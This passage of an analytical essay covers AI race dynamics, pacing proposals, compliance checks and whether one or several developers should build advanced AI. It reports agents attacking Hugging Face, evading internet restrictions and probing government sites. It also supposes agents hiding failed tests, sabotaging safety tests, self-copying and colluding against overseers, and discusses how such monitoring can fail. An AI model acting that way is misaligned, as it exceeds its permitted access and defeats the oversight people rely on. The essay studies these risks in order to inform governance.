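| 3.1% | About 9 months |
| 3.5% | About 4 years |
| 4% | About 9 years |
| 5% or more | Any delay |

A delay of a few months makes very little difference here unless the risk is just above 3%. It matters more during a takeoff, when everything happens faster. If profits, risk and discounting all moved ten times as fast, restraint would break down after a tenth of the delay, which is about four weeks at the lowest of the three risks and about 11 months at the highest. Several months of secret internal use, harmless in a slow industry, could restart a race.

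Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before release, perhaps through an evaluator such as METR working inside each company. The commitment helps the firm that makes it as well as its rivals, because rivals that cannot see the firm's progress have less reason to hold back.

### When faster news makes stopping harder

Detecting a rival's actions sooner does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that would both prefer to stop for good, but each fears that the other might be the kind that never stops. When one firm stops, the other finds out only after a random delay.

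Suppose each firm thinks there is only a 10% chance that the other is willing to stop. The outcomes below treat the paper's unit of time as a year and use its illustrative values, which include a very high level of danger, equivalent to a 63% chance of disaster in a year of racing.

| Average time to notice that a rival has stopped | Outcome if both firms are in fact willing to stop |
|---|---|
| 24 months | They may stop together or race until disaster |
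| 15 months | They race until disaster |
| 9 months | Racing forever is no longer stable |

If news that a rival has stopped takes two years to arrive, waiting for it is so dangerous that a firm may prefer to stop on an agreed date and hope the rival does the same. If the news takes 15 months, waiting is less dangerous, so each firm waits for the other and neither stops. If it takes nine months, a firm that stops first can expect a willing rival to follow soon enough to justify the risk.

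This complicates gradual improvements to monitoring, but only in a narrow range of cases. With these values, faster news does harm only if each firm thinks its rival has between about a 7% and a 12% chance of stopping. Above that range, the firms can stop early however long the news takes, so a modest increase in trust would remove the problem. Much faster monitoring would also remove it.

### Sharing safety methods

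If a laboratory finds a better way to detect that a model is deceiving its users, every other laboratory can use it without taking anything away from the first. The main complication is that laboratories may respond to safer models by going faster. Gan's calculations show how large that response might be. He models more productive safety research rather than sharing, but sharing would have much the same effect.

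| Speed at which safety knowledge grows | Risk if laboratories keep their old pace | Research share they choose instead | Risk at the new share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| 2 times | 32% | 95% | 44% |

The laboratories lose between a quarter and a third of the safety gain by racing faster. If sharing had the same effect as tripling the computing each laboratory uses for safety, safety knowledge would grow about 1.37 times as fast under Gan's formula, and the risk would fall to between 59% and 66%. This is probably close to the most that three laboratories could gain from sharing, because some of their safety research must overlap.

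Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also develop faster when safety research improves, but this is much less of a concern there. If the firms are already holding back to the pace of safety knowledge, faster safety progress lets them advance sooner without increasing the danger. It also makes racing less attractive, though it never rules it out. Even if safety knowledge advances at nearly full speed, both firms may still race when the risk is low enough.

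A more serious objection is that many safety methods also make models more capable. One example is the problem Anthropic gave its team of Claude agents, which was how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. A solution would help people keep control of systems they can't fully check. It would also let developers train models on hard tasks whose results nobody can judge reliably, which would make those models more useful and probably better at AI research. Methods that stop a coding agent from cheating on its tests also improve both safety and capability. Laboratories that share such methods for safety reasons are therefore also sharing ways to make models more capable.

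Whether this is a good reason to keep a safety method secret depends on how much the method helps safety and how much it helps capabilities. In Gan's model, if the laboratories keep their research share at 50% and a shared method makes safety knowledge grow 1.25 times as fast, the risk falls from 75% to 63%. To cancel that benefit, the method would also have to make capabilities research a little over 50% more productive and shorten the takeoff from 18 months to about 13.5. Gan doesn't make this calculation, but it follows from his equations. On these numbers, sharing is worthwhile unless the method helps capabilities at least twice as much as it helps safety.

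The ratio depends on how fast safety research reduces danger in the first place, a rate Gan chose to fit a scenario. It also depends on the laboratories using the method for both purposes. A company under commercial pressure might adopt only the part that makes its models more useful.

### Sharing reports of incidents

An incident report can prevent the same failure at other companies, and is especially valuable if their models share a flaw. If one company reports that its agents have been hiding failed tests, the others can look for the same behaviour before they give their agents more responsibility.

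Competitors also learn from incident reports how dangerous their own research is. In the example of two firms with growing profits, racing is the only stable outcome if the yearly risk is below 3%, and it stops being stable above 5%. Suppose both firms believe the risk is 2%, and a series of incidents convinces them it is 6%. Each would then have a selfish reason to hold back, without any change in the law or the technology. But both have to see the evidence, because a firm that keeps an incident to itself may be the only one that slows down. A long run of reports showing little harm could make firms more willing to race.

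A company may not report a failure because doing so could embarrass it, invite lawsuits, or reveal what its unreleased models can do. METR's assessment of Anthropic was about risk, yet Anthropic redacted much of it, partly because the details could have helped rivals go faster. A report can describe a failure without revealing the training method, but outsiders then find it harder to tell whether their own systems have the same weakness.

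### Existing exchanges and competition law

Companies already have places to exchange safety information. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

In September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. According to Gan, the companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards, but they don't have to publish the results of their audits. The companies could therefore share good safety practices without revealing how far their AI has advanced.

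Gan cites a warning from the law firm Crowell & Moring that the accord's regular meetings between competitors may raise concerns under competition law, which exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to charge more or produce less. American law does allow some cooperation. The Justice Department judges qualifying joint research and work on common standards under a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. Gan thinks his results support treating safety standards and limits on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but he doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless.

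The legal risk probably differs between the four kinds of information. Sharing safety methods and incidents looks most like ordinary joint research. Sharing details of unreleased models is riskier, because companies could use them to coordinate their launches or prices. Yet the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's paper need exactly this knowledge to hold back without an outside rule. An evaluator inside each company could reduce the problem by telling the others only whether that company has passed an agreed level of capability, and keeping its product plans and release dates confidential.

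## Slowing or stopping the loop

A company can order its staff to stop its own self-improvement loop, but nobody can give that order when the loop runs through several companies.

Each company also has a reason to keep going until the others stop. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. If every laboratory except the least cautious one slows down, that laboratory eventually catches up and then sets the pace. The laboratories may also get no obvious warning. In the earlier example of three connected laboratories, each one's own tests would show improvements dying away while the network as a whole amplified them.

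The loop has few participants. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September 2026. Endorsing a slowdown takes little effort, but negotiating with four companies is far easier than negotiating with four hundred.

Those companies also depend on the same few chip suppliers. In Gan's model of the takeoff, computing capacity doubles every six months. If suppliers stopped delivering new chips when the takeoff began, and the laboratories kept using half of their existing chips for research, the takeoff would last about 32 months instead of 18. Gan doesn't calculate this, but it follows from his equations. So a freeze on new chips could add more than a year without any laboratory agreeing to hold back. It would not stop the loop, because laboratories can keep improving their software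 on the chips they already have.

Improvements also take time to spread between organisations, which gives governments a chance to react. If the network reproduction number is 1.1 and improvements take six months to lead to better research, a small lead can grow by at most 21% in a year. If the number is 1.5 and the cycle takes one month, the same lead could grow 130-fold. Governments therefore have a much better chance to react early on, before automation has shortened the cycle.

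### What it takes to get below the threshold

The three-laboratory example can also show which measures would end self-amplification. Each laboratory again receives a transfer of 0.2 from each of the others, but the table now includes stronger internal loops. The network amplifies small improvements wherever the number in the table is above 1.

| Each laboratory's own value | All three connected | One laboratory leaves | All transfer stops |
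|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

If each laboratory's own value is 0.7, the amplification would end if one laboratory left or if all three cut their transfers by a little over a quarter. At 0.9, one departure would not be enough, and all three would have to cut their transfers by more than three quarters. At 1.1, neither measure would work because each laboratory amplifies improvements by itself. Even if two laboratories closed, the third would stay above the threshold.

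Reducing the realised gain from AI research everywhere would work in all three cases, because it would shrink both the laboratories' own values and the transfers. The cuts would need to be a little over 9%, 23% and 33%, respectively. Cooperation between laboratories is therefore part of the problem in the weaker cases, but in the strongest case a rule has to cover the work inside every laboratory.

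To leave the network, a laboratory has to stop both contributing to it and learning from it. A deep cut in its research effort is not enough. Suppose own values are 0.7, there is no delay, and hardening alone would shrink a small lead at a rate of 1 a year. In the connected network, the lead grows at 0.10 a year. If one laboratory cuts its effort by 90%, the lead still grows at about 0.03 a year, but if that laboratory leaves, the lead shrinks at 0.10 a year.

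Progress can stay fast even below the threshold. In a network at 0.9, each improvement still leads, over many rounds, to a total improvement ten times its own size. A government that wants more time before the most powerful systems arrive would also have to limit research effort, which might gain more time than pushing the network from 1.1 to 0.9.

### What different measures act on

Ord lists possible restrictions on self-improvement, including close monitoring, required human control, limits on how much capability may rise each month, pauses at set levels of capability, and bans on certain approaches. In Burtsev's terms, most proposed measures act on one of four quantities.

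| Quantity | Examples | Effect on the reproduction number | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | Limits on chips or on the research share; postponed training runs | Usually none | Slows research soon, but less than proportionally |
| Gain | Limits on the research that AI may do; bans on some approaches | Lowers it inside each laboratory and across the network | Slows research more as automation advances |
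| Cycle time | Waiting periods; compulsory review before internal use | None | Lowers the cap on how fast a lead can grow |
| Transfer | Security for weights and methods; rules on who may use a model | Lowers it for the network only | Slows followers most |

The categories overlap somewhat. For example, a limit on chips also reduces closure if a shortage of computing capacity then delays work on good ideas.

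Pauses in research are much less effective if chips keep arriving. Under Gan's equations, a 12-month halt to capabilities research at the start of the takeoff delays its end by only about five months, because the laboratories have four times as much computing capacity when they resume. The same halt after 15 months delays the end by almost 11 months, and at that point half of the model's capability scale and three quarters of the danger still lie ahead. A late pause is therefore more useful than an early one, provided that people recognise the right moment and can still enforce the pause. If chips were frozen too, the pause would delay the end by the full 12 months whenever it happened.

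Amodei's proposed waiting period would lengthen each cycle of self-improvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out principles for a law that would include a speed limit on self-improvement. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to advance the next frontier models, except for safety work, and that a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic's own rule sets a wait of only 14 days.

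The table shows how such waits would lower Burtsev's cap on the growth rate of a small lead when the reproduction number is 1.5.

| Waiting period | Cap with a six-month cycle | Cap with a one-month cycle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 a year | 4.9 a year |
| 14 days | 0.75 a year | 3.3 a year |
| 60 days | 0.61 a year | 1.6 a year |
| 90 days | 0.54 a year | 1.2 a year |

A 14-day wait makes little difference at the slower cycle. If automation cut the rest of the cycle to a month, a 14-day wait would lower the cap by almost a third, and a 90-day wait would lower it by three quarters. Amodei's comparison of the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor is apt in this respect. The wait also sets a minimum cycle time, which by Ord's argument prevents growth towards infinity at a finite date. It doesn't bring the reproduction number below 1, so improvements would still build on each other.

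A company could try to avoid the wait by making many small updates, none of which counts as a large gain in capability, or by improving the software around an older model. If Ord is right that the quick parts of the work contribute too little by themselves, this loophole matters less than the exemption for safety research, which could cover a lot of useful work.

Under Amodei's fifth principle, which doesn't fit any single row of the table of measures, a regulator would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. Companies couldn't offset this rule by finding better algorithms, as they could with a limit on chips. The rule resembles the restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms advance only as fast as safety knowledge does. But in that model, everyone can see how far safety has progressed, whereas a real agency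 would have to decide how to measure it. Amodei proposes no values for the thresholds.

### When only one laboratory holds back

Gan calculates what happens if one of three racing laboratories limits its research and the other two respond in their own interest. If none of them limits its research, all three put 50% of their computing into research, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%.

| Restrained laboratory's research share | Rivals' research share | Probability of catastrophe | Probability if all three had the same limit | Share of the common rule's benefit |
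|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

A reduction from 75% to 57% is substantial, but a laboratory has to almost stop competing to achieve it, and even then it gets less than a third of the benefit that a shared rule would bring.

The rivals slow down because they have more to lose in a catastrophe. With one competitor almost out of the race, each of the other two has about a 50% chance of winning the prize instead of 33%. Each also has a stronger reason to beat the one serious rival left, but the greater potential loss slightly outweighs this. The balance depends on the size of the prize relative to what a laboratory is worth without it. If the prize were smaller, slight restraint by one laboratory would make its rivals speed up.

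The laboratories in Gan's model don't learn from each other, which probably makes restraint look less effective than it is. If rivals rely on the restrained laboratory's papers, tools or model outputs, they will slow down for lack of new material, whatever their incentives. The effect would be largest for a leader with many followers, and smallest for a laboratory whose rivals are already making the same discoveries.

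In Gan's model, a promise by all three laboratories to keep to the share that is best for the group would not be stable, and the temptation to cheat doesn't fall when everyone else complies. If the others kept the promise, a laboratory that secretly gained a month would raise its expected payoff by about 2.75%, while the added danger would lower that payoff by less than 0.1%.

### The pauses of 2026

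OpenAI stopped some of its work twice after its agents misbehaved. In July, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused part of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026).

In late September OpenAI announced a wider pause of "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause to an agent that got around internet restrictions on 20 September. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters reported soon afterwards that OpenAI had also shelved the October release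 of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

As OpenAI worded it, the September pause affected more of the loop than a halt to training would. AI research agents need tools to write and run code, so the company would also have lost its best models' help with research. In Burtsev's terms, such a pause reduces gain as well as effort while it lasts.

Anthropic's pause was planned. Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had postponed the main training run of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and said no incident had caused it. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued, which would make up some but not all of the lost time. Dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities to areas such as safety and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were to follow. Anthropic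 had also begun training its sensitive models on isolated computing clusters, which makes theft harder and so limits transfer to other organisations.

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary, says that Anthropic had paused general releases of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. The pause protects the public and gives rivals less to copy, but it doesn't stop Anthropic from using those models for its own research after 14 days. A long pause could therefore increase the secret lead that, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, makes restraint hard to sustain.

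Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. The median leader on Epoch AI's index has held first place for about as long, seven weeks. But the postponement happens only once, while Anthropic's 14-day rule delays every turn of the loop. After three turns, the rule will have delayed Anthropic by as much as the postponement.

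Other companies kept releasing models. 9to5Mac reported that xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, before OpenAI announced its first pause, and that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, after the announcement. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Freedom Bunker quotes a critic who contrasted Google's progress towards self-improvement with Amodei's plea for the government to stop it.

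These releases are poor evidence of how rivals responded to Anthropic's delay. Google released its last model 12 days before Amodei announced the delay. If that model took about three months to train, which is Forethought's estimate for a leading model, Google had started by mid-August, before OpenAI's wider pause and before the laboratories endorsed a slower pace. Releases in the spring of 2027 will be the first that could reflect the delay. Even then, outsiders would need to know when each company started training and how much computing power it gave to research, because a company could change either and still keep to its release schedule.

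### Proposals for a common pace

Laboratory staff had asked for help with the coordination problem before their chief executives did. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and Fudenberg and Koh put the number at more than 1,300 by late September. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan were among them. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, which made the statement easier to sign. This was also realistic, since they wrote that the world lacked the tools to slow down deliberately.

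In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), saying that companies had to slow capability growth so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. One of his two reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. According to Diario TI, he proposed that companies accept embedded evaluators, that democratic governments and the industry regulate the pace together, and that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. Anthropic committed to accepting evaluators, and the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same.

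Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work within a company, with access similar to an employee's. They could notice a dangerous training run long before a product launch, and might reassure rivals that the company was keeping its word. But someone else has to decide what happens when they object. Amodei compares the arrangement to banking supervision, where supervisors can impose penalties. Without a law giving them similar powers, embedded evaluators depend on the company's willingness to listen.

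In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown that preserved everyone's position would suit the company in front. This is a good reason not to let Amodei write the rules, but it doesn't show that a slower pace would be a mistake. In Gan's model, the laboratories that are behind would also benefit from a common rule, because all of them face the same danger.

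The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence does not address pace and has no penalties. It commits each company to internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Gan tests the effect of more safety work by raising every laboratory's safety share from 5% to 25%. The racing laboratories respond by raising their research share from 50% to 75%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. With the same 25% safety share and a common limit on research, the probability would be 4%.

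That comparison may be too harsh on the accord, because Gan's laboratories cannot respond to what an audit finds at a rival. Real companies might find it easier to hold back if audits showed them each other's progress, but the accord lets them keep the results private.

By the end of November Amodei had concluded that voluntary measures were not enough, because a single company that ignored them could endanger the public. Besides the waiting period and the capability thresholds, he proposed mandatory risk assessments before training or internal use, mandatory outside testing, and embedded evaluators at every frontier company. Under his proposal, regulators could block a training run as well as a release. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own statement a few hours later. According to UA.News, they proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed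 human intelligence.

People criticised Amodei's plan for opposite reasons. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that AI safety experts think it would not stop the most dangerous advances. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on superintelligent AI instead. By contrast, Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, worried about who would control the officials who could shut AI down, and thought that large companies would shape the rules to keep competitors out. Amodei would apply the law only to frontier companies, which would spare small firms the cost but wouldn't prevent large ones from influencing the rules.

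Amodei rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He also argues that a successful company can make its rivals copy its safety practices. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that this encourages those rivals to race too, and that by Amodei's own account a company could set the example from second place. If so, Anthropic could give up more of its lead than it has so far and still influence its rivals.

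### Checking compliance

To Vima reported that when Anthropic first argued for the option of a slowdown, in June 2026, its staff also proposed a global agreement with a way to verify that competitors complied. How hard it would be to verify compliance depends on what the agreement limits.

A limit on the total number of chips is the easiest to check. Inspectors can compare suppliers' delivery records with what they find in the data centres, and a large data centre is hard to hide because it uses so much electricity. A limit on the share of computing used for research is harder to check, because the same chips can serve customers in the morning and run experiments in the afternoon. Inspectors would need records of the jobs run on the chips, and they would have to check whether work labelled as serving customers was really the company's own AI agents doing research.

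To enforce a waiting period, an evaluator has to know when a model finished training and what the company used it for afterwards. It could learn both from access logs that the company cannot alter. The evaluator would still have to judge whether a project was safety research.

Limits on automated research are the hardest to verify. An agent that writes code for the next model looks much like one that writes code for a billing page, and companies have legitimate reasons to use thousands of both. Evaluators could grade a sample of internal tasks, as Anthropic did, but with their own grader. They could also check the results against the actual pace of progress. A company would deserve a closer look if its models improved much faster than its declared effort could explain.

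Compliance with rules against transfer is easier to verify for finished models than for ideas. Auditors can test whether a company protects its model weights, and attempted break-ins can show where the defences are weak, but auditors cannot prove that a former employee kept quiet about a training method.

The speed of verification also matters. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, so a similar inquiry could just fit into a 90-day wait, but not a 14-day one. Evaluators who worked inside the company all year would not have to start from nothing each time.

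Even excellent evaluators could miss amplification between companies if each studied only one laboratory. To detect it, they would have to combine their data on how much each laboratory gains from the others' work. They could give a regulator the resulting estimates without revealing the underlying methods to competitors. Neither the accord nor the published accounts of Amodei's principles provide for such a measurement.

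### China

The most common objection to slowing down is that an American law would not bind Chinese developers. Whether Chinese companies would overtake American ones depends on how much of their progress comes from following them, which includes training on American models' outputs, using methods that others have already shown to work, and theft. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind, and that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow closely.

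In the earlier copying example, the follower gained 6 points a year by itself and copied enough to keep pace with a leader gaining 10. If the leader slows to 7, the follower also ends up gaining 7 and stays 2 points behind. If the leader slows to 5, the follower passes it. If the leader stops, the follower draws level after about a year and then continues at 6. A leader can therefore slow its followers to the pace they can manage alone, but no further. This supports a moderate slowdown by one country much more than a complete stop.

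ChinaTalk compares American limits on computing or automated research with delays to public releases. The limits would shrink American companies' lead, but probably not eliminate it. One reason is that each step in capability takes a multiple of the computing power needed for the last, so losing chips reduces capability less than one might expect. By Cunningham and colleagues' conversion, if a laboratory trained its models with half the computing power, they would score about 4.5 points lower on Epoch AI's index, which is less than four months of progress at 15 points a year. This estimate ignores the experiments the laboratory would also have to give up. Delaying public releases would probably preserve the true lead, because Chinese companies would have fewer new models to learn from, but it wouldn't slow the loop inside American companies.

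ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate without waiting for an agreement with China. This is plausible for a modest limit, but it relies on an estimate of how much Chinese companies gain from following American ones, and the measured lags don't show whether Chinese companies copied advances or discovered them independently. The conclusion would also be weaker if China obtained many more chips. Amodei wants to combine domestic rules with controls on chip exports and limits on China's remote use of data centres. This would make a slowdown safer for the United States but might make an agreement harder to reach.

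TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China called the September proposals a "Cold War tactic". But later that month, Axios reported that the US and Chinese governments had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. Their public statements used different names for the arrangement. An incident channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI, and neither government has announced such a limit.

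## Many developers or one project

Slowing the loop would be simpler if only one organisation ran it. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers what would happen if the US government followed this advice and put all American AGI development under its direct control. The leading companies could also merge without government involvement. Either step would affect the other two kinds of control: whether people keep directing the AI systems, and whether anyone gains power that nobody else can check.

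People who prefer several developers argue that one company's failure need not decide the outcome, that different companies' AI systems can check each other, that outsiders can compare the companies, and that power stays divided. Each of these claims is true only under some conditions.

### One failure among three

Suppose three developers each have a 10% chance of losing control of their AI systems, and that their failures are independent. The chance that all three avoid failure is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, which leaves a 27% chance that at least one fails. If one failure is enough for disaster, a single project with the same 10% risk is much safer. But if the other two developers can always contain a lone failure, disaster happens only when at least two fail, which has a 2.8% chance.

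A failure is easier to contain if somebody notices it early and can still shut the systems down. For example, a company might discover that its research agents have been sabotaging safety tests, switch them off, and use a rival's model to look for damage in its code. But a single failure may be fatal if the agents have already copied themselves to computers elsewhere, or if an AI has helped someone release an engineered virus. Other developers' systems must also be strong enough to help contain the failure, and they may not be if the failing developer is far ahead.

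In practice, the other developers would probably contain some lone failures and miss the rest. If every organisation faces a 10% risk, they would have to contain about 70% of lone failures for three developers to be as safe as one project. But rivalry might push each company's risk above 10%, and a single project could be safer or more reckless than any of the companies.

### When developers fail together

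The developers may not fail independently. In the middle column below, half of each developer's risk comes from a flaw all three share, such as a training method that hides deception instead of removing it.

| | Independent failures | Half of the risk is shared | All of the risk is shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one developer fails | 27% | 19% | 10% |
| At least two fail | 2.8% | 5.8% | 10% |
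| All three fail | 0.1% | 5.0% | 10% |

Correlation between developers' failures makes it less likely that any of them fails but more likely that several fail at once. If all of the risk is shared, three developers are exactly as risky as one. Correlation is therefore a problem mainly for people who were relying on the other developers to contain the damage.

Plenty of evidence indicates that current models share weaknesses. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites findings that models from different companies choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. The number of companies may therefore overstate how varied the models are. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a test by Nogueira and colleagues in which 12 models wrote programs for 224 problems. Different models' programs failed on the same tests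 far more often than independent programs would. A majority vote among five of them improved reliability, but by less than half as much as independence would have allowed.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These figures are weaker evidence of shared flaws in reasoning than they seem, because all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction when something surprising happens. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any flaw.

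The similarity may increase as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even after adjusting for accuracy. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and a preliminary analysis suggested that changing the architecture might not be enough to reverse it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern in three datasets. Both papers predate the models developers were using for research in late 2026.

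Models can also fail together when somebody misleads them. In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), giving language models deliberately false information caused market errors five to seven times as large as random noise did, because the models all went wrong at the same time. Using models from more companies did not remove the main cause. The effect could be weaker or stronger in real markets.

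All of these experiments involve ordinary mistakes. Nobody has measured whether developers would lose control of their research agents for the same reasons, and two models that misread the same exam question may not share hidden aims. Still, developers share so much training data and research that their failures are very unlikely to be completely independent.

Sharing safety methods can also make failures more correlated. Suppose all three developers adopt a method that cuts each one's risk from 10% to 5%, but they now fail only together. The chance of any failure falls from 27% to 5%, while the chance that at least two fail rises from 2.8% to 5%. Sharing is clearly better unless the developers are very good at containing each other's failures. They could avoid most of the drawback by sharing methods while each keeps some checks the others don't use.

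### Rival systems as checks

A company could use a competitor's model to review what its own agents have done. If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults, and their misses are independent, together they miss 1%. But if half of the faults the first reviewer misses are ones neither model can recognise, together they miss at least 5%.

Models can also be too lenient when they review other models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites research in which model judges favoured models that resembled them. A model from another company is probably still a better reviewer than a copy of the model under review. Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude leads would be more convincing if another company's model had graded the same tasks.

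Yudkowsky raised with Hanson the more worrying possibility that AI systems from different developers cooperate against the people overseeing them. To do this today, two systems would need compatible aims, some way to communicate or predict each other's behaviour, and enough trust that neither reported the other. Having different developers might make compatible aims less likely, but doesn't rule them out. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of research on AI safety and AI ethics, found only six papers that connected the two fields on collusion, correlated failures and failed coordination between systems.

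An evaluator could test for collusion by planting faults in one system's work and seeing whether the other reports them, though a capable enough system might recognise the test. Few companies would send their research code to a competitor's servers for review, so the evaluator would probably have to run the competitor's model on isolated computers.

### The least secure developer

Other developers can do very little to contain a theft. If three developers have equally good models, a thief only has to steal one of them. If two of the companies each have a 1% chance of losing their model weights and the third has a 50% chance, the chance that a thief gets a leading model is 51%. However much the first two spend on their own security, they can't lower that chance below 50%.

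Damage can also spread without a theft. The July 2026 attack hit Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI's agents worked.

Some attacks could affect every developer at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper about insuring AI, lists corrupted training data, tricks that get past every model's safeguards, and malicious instructions that spread from agent to agent. A flaw in a common protocol for connecting agents to software would have a similar effect. Having several developers protects against these attacks only if their defences differ.

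### Comparison and divided power

Competition can improve safety. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that competitors have the expertise and the motive to look for faults in each other's systems. They may also publish safety research to appear more responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell which ones are safer.

In late 2026, customers and regulators often couldn't compare AI companies' safety because the companies didn't report on a common scale. Common tests would make comparison much more useful. If one company claimed that its research agents couldn't be monitored properly, a regulator could point to another company that monitored its own agents properly. But comparison wouldn't reveal a fault that every company had.

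Having several suppliers also makes it easier to withdraw a dangerous model. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, most companies that build AI applications keep a backup from a different provider, so a government can shut down one provider's model without shutting down every service that uses it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that when hospitals, banks and schools all depend on a few models, a fault in one can affect all of them. If a single project supplied everyone, ministers might hesitate to switch off a model even when they had good evidence that it was dangerous.

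Forethought's strongest argument for having several developers is that it guards against concentration of power. A leader might give an AI system a secret loyalty, a hidden tendency to serve that person's interests over everyone else's. With several developers, more people outside the leader's organisation have the skill to discover it. Each developer also has to sell good models to keep up with the others, so the rest of society gets access to powerful AI, whereas a monopoly could keep its best systems for itself.

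Having several companies doesn't always divide power. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one respondent imagined the three largest AI companies selling data to a government that uses it for surveillance. In this example, the companies compete, but none restrains the government. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that neither concentrated nor widespread access is safe in itself. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe from concentrated power also has to explain how the influence turns harmful and why courts, elections or other ways of correcting it fail.

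Developers also can't balance each other if one gains a decisive strategic advantage. Forethought suggests governments could prevent this by overseeing the leading developer closely, requiring it to sell cheap access to models almost as good as its best, or making it sell the weights of weaker models to rivals. Those weaker models would have a tenth of the best model's effective compute, which puts them roughly a year behind at the measured pace of progress.

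Such a rule would limit the leader's power but somewhat weaken the other kinds of control. More organisations would hold weights that a thief could steal, and transfer between laboratories would increase, which could push a network over the threshold for self-amplification. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends keeping frontier AI available to many parties and spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries. Spreading data centres divides power without giving every owner a copy of the best model.

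### Harm without a faulty system

The three-developer example assumes that disaster starts when a developer's AI fails. Critch (2021) argues in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* that harm can also come from interactions among many systems, with no single person or machine mainly responsible.

In his main story, competing software companies sell an assistant that can manage a business. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so nearly all companies automate. The automated companies trade mostly with each other, too fast for governments or even their own boards to follow, while selling people plenty of cheap goods. By the time people understand that the system is working against them, they depend on it too heavily to shut it down. The companies eventually use up the farmland, water and air that people need.

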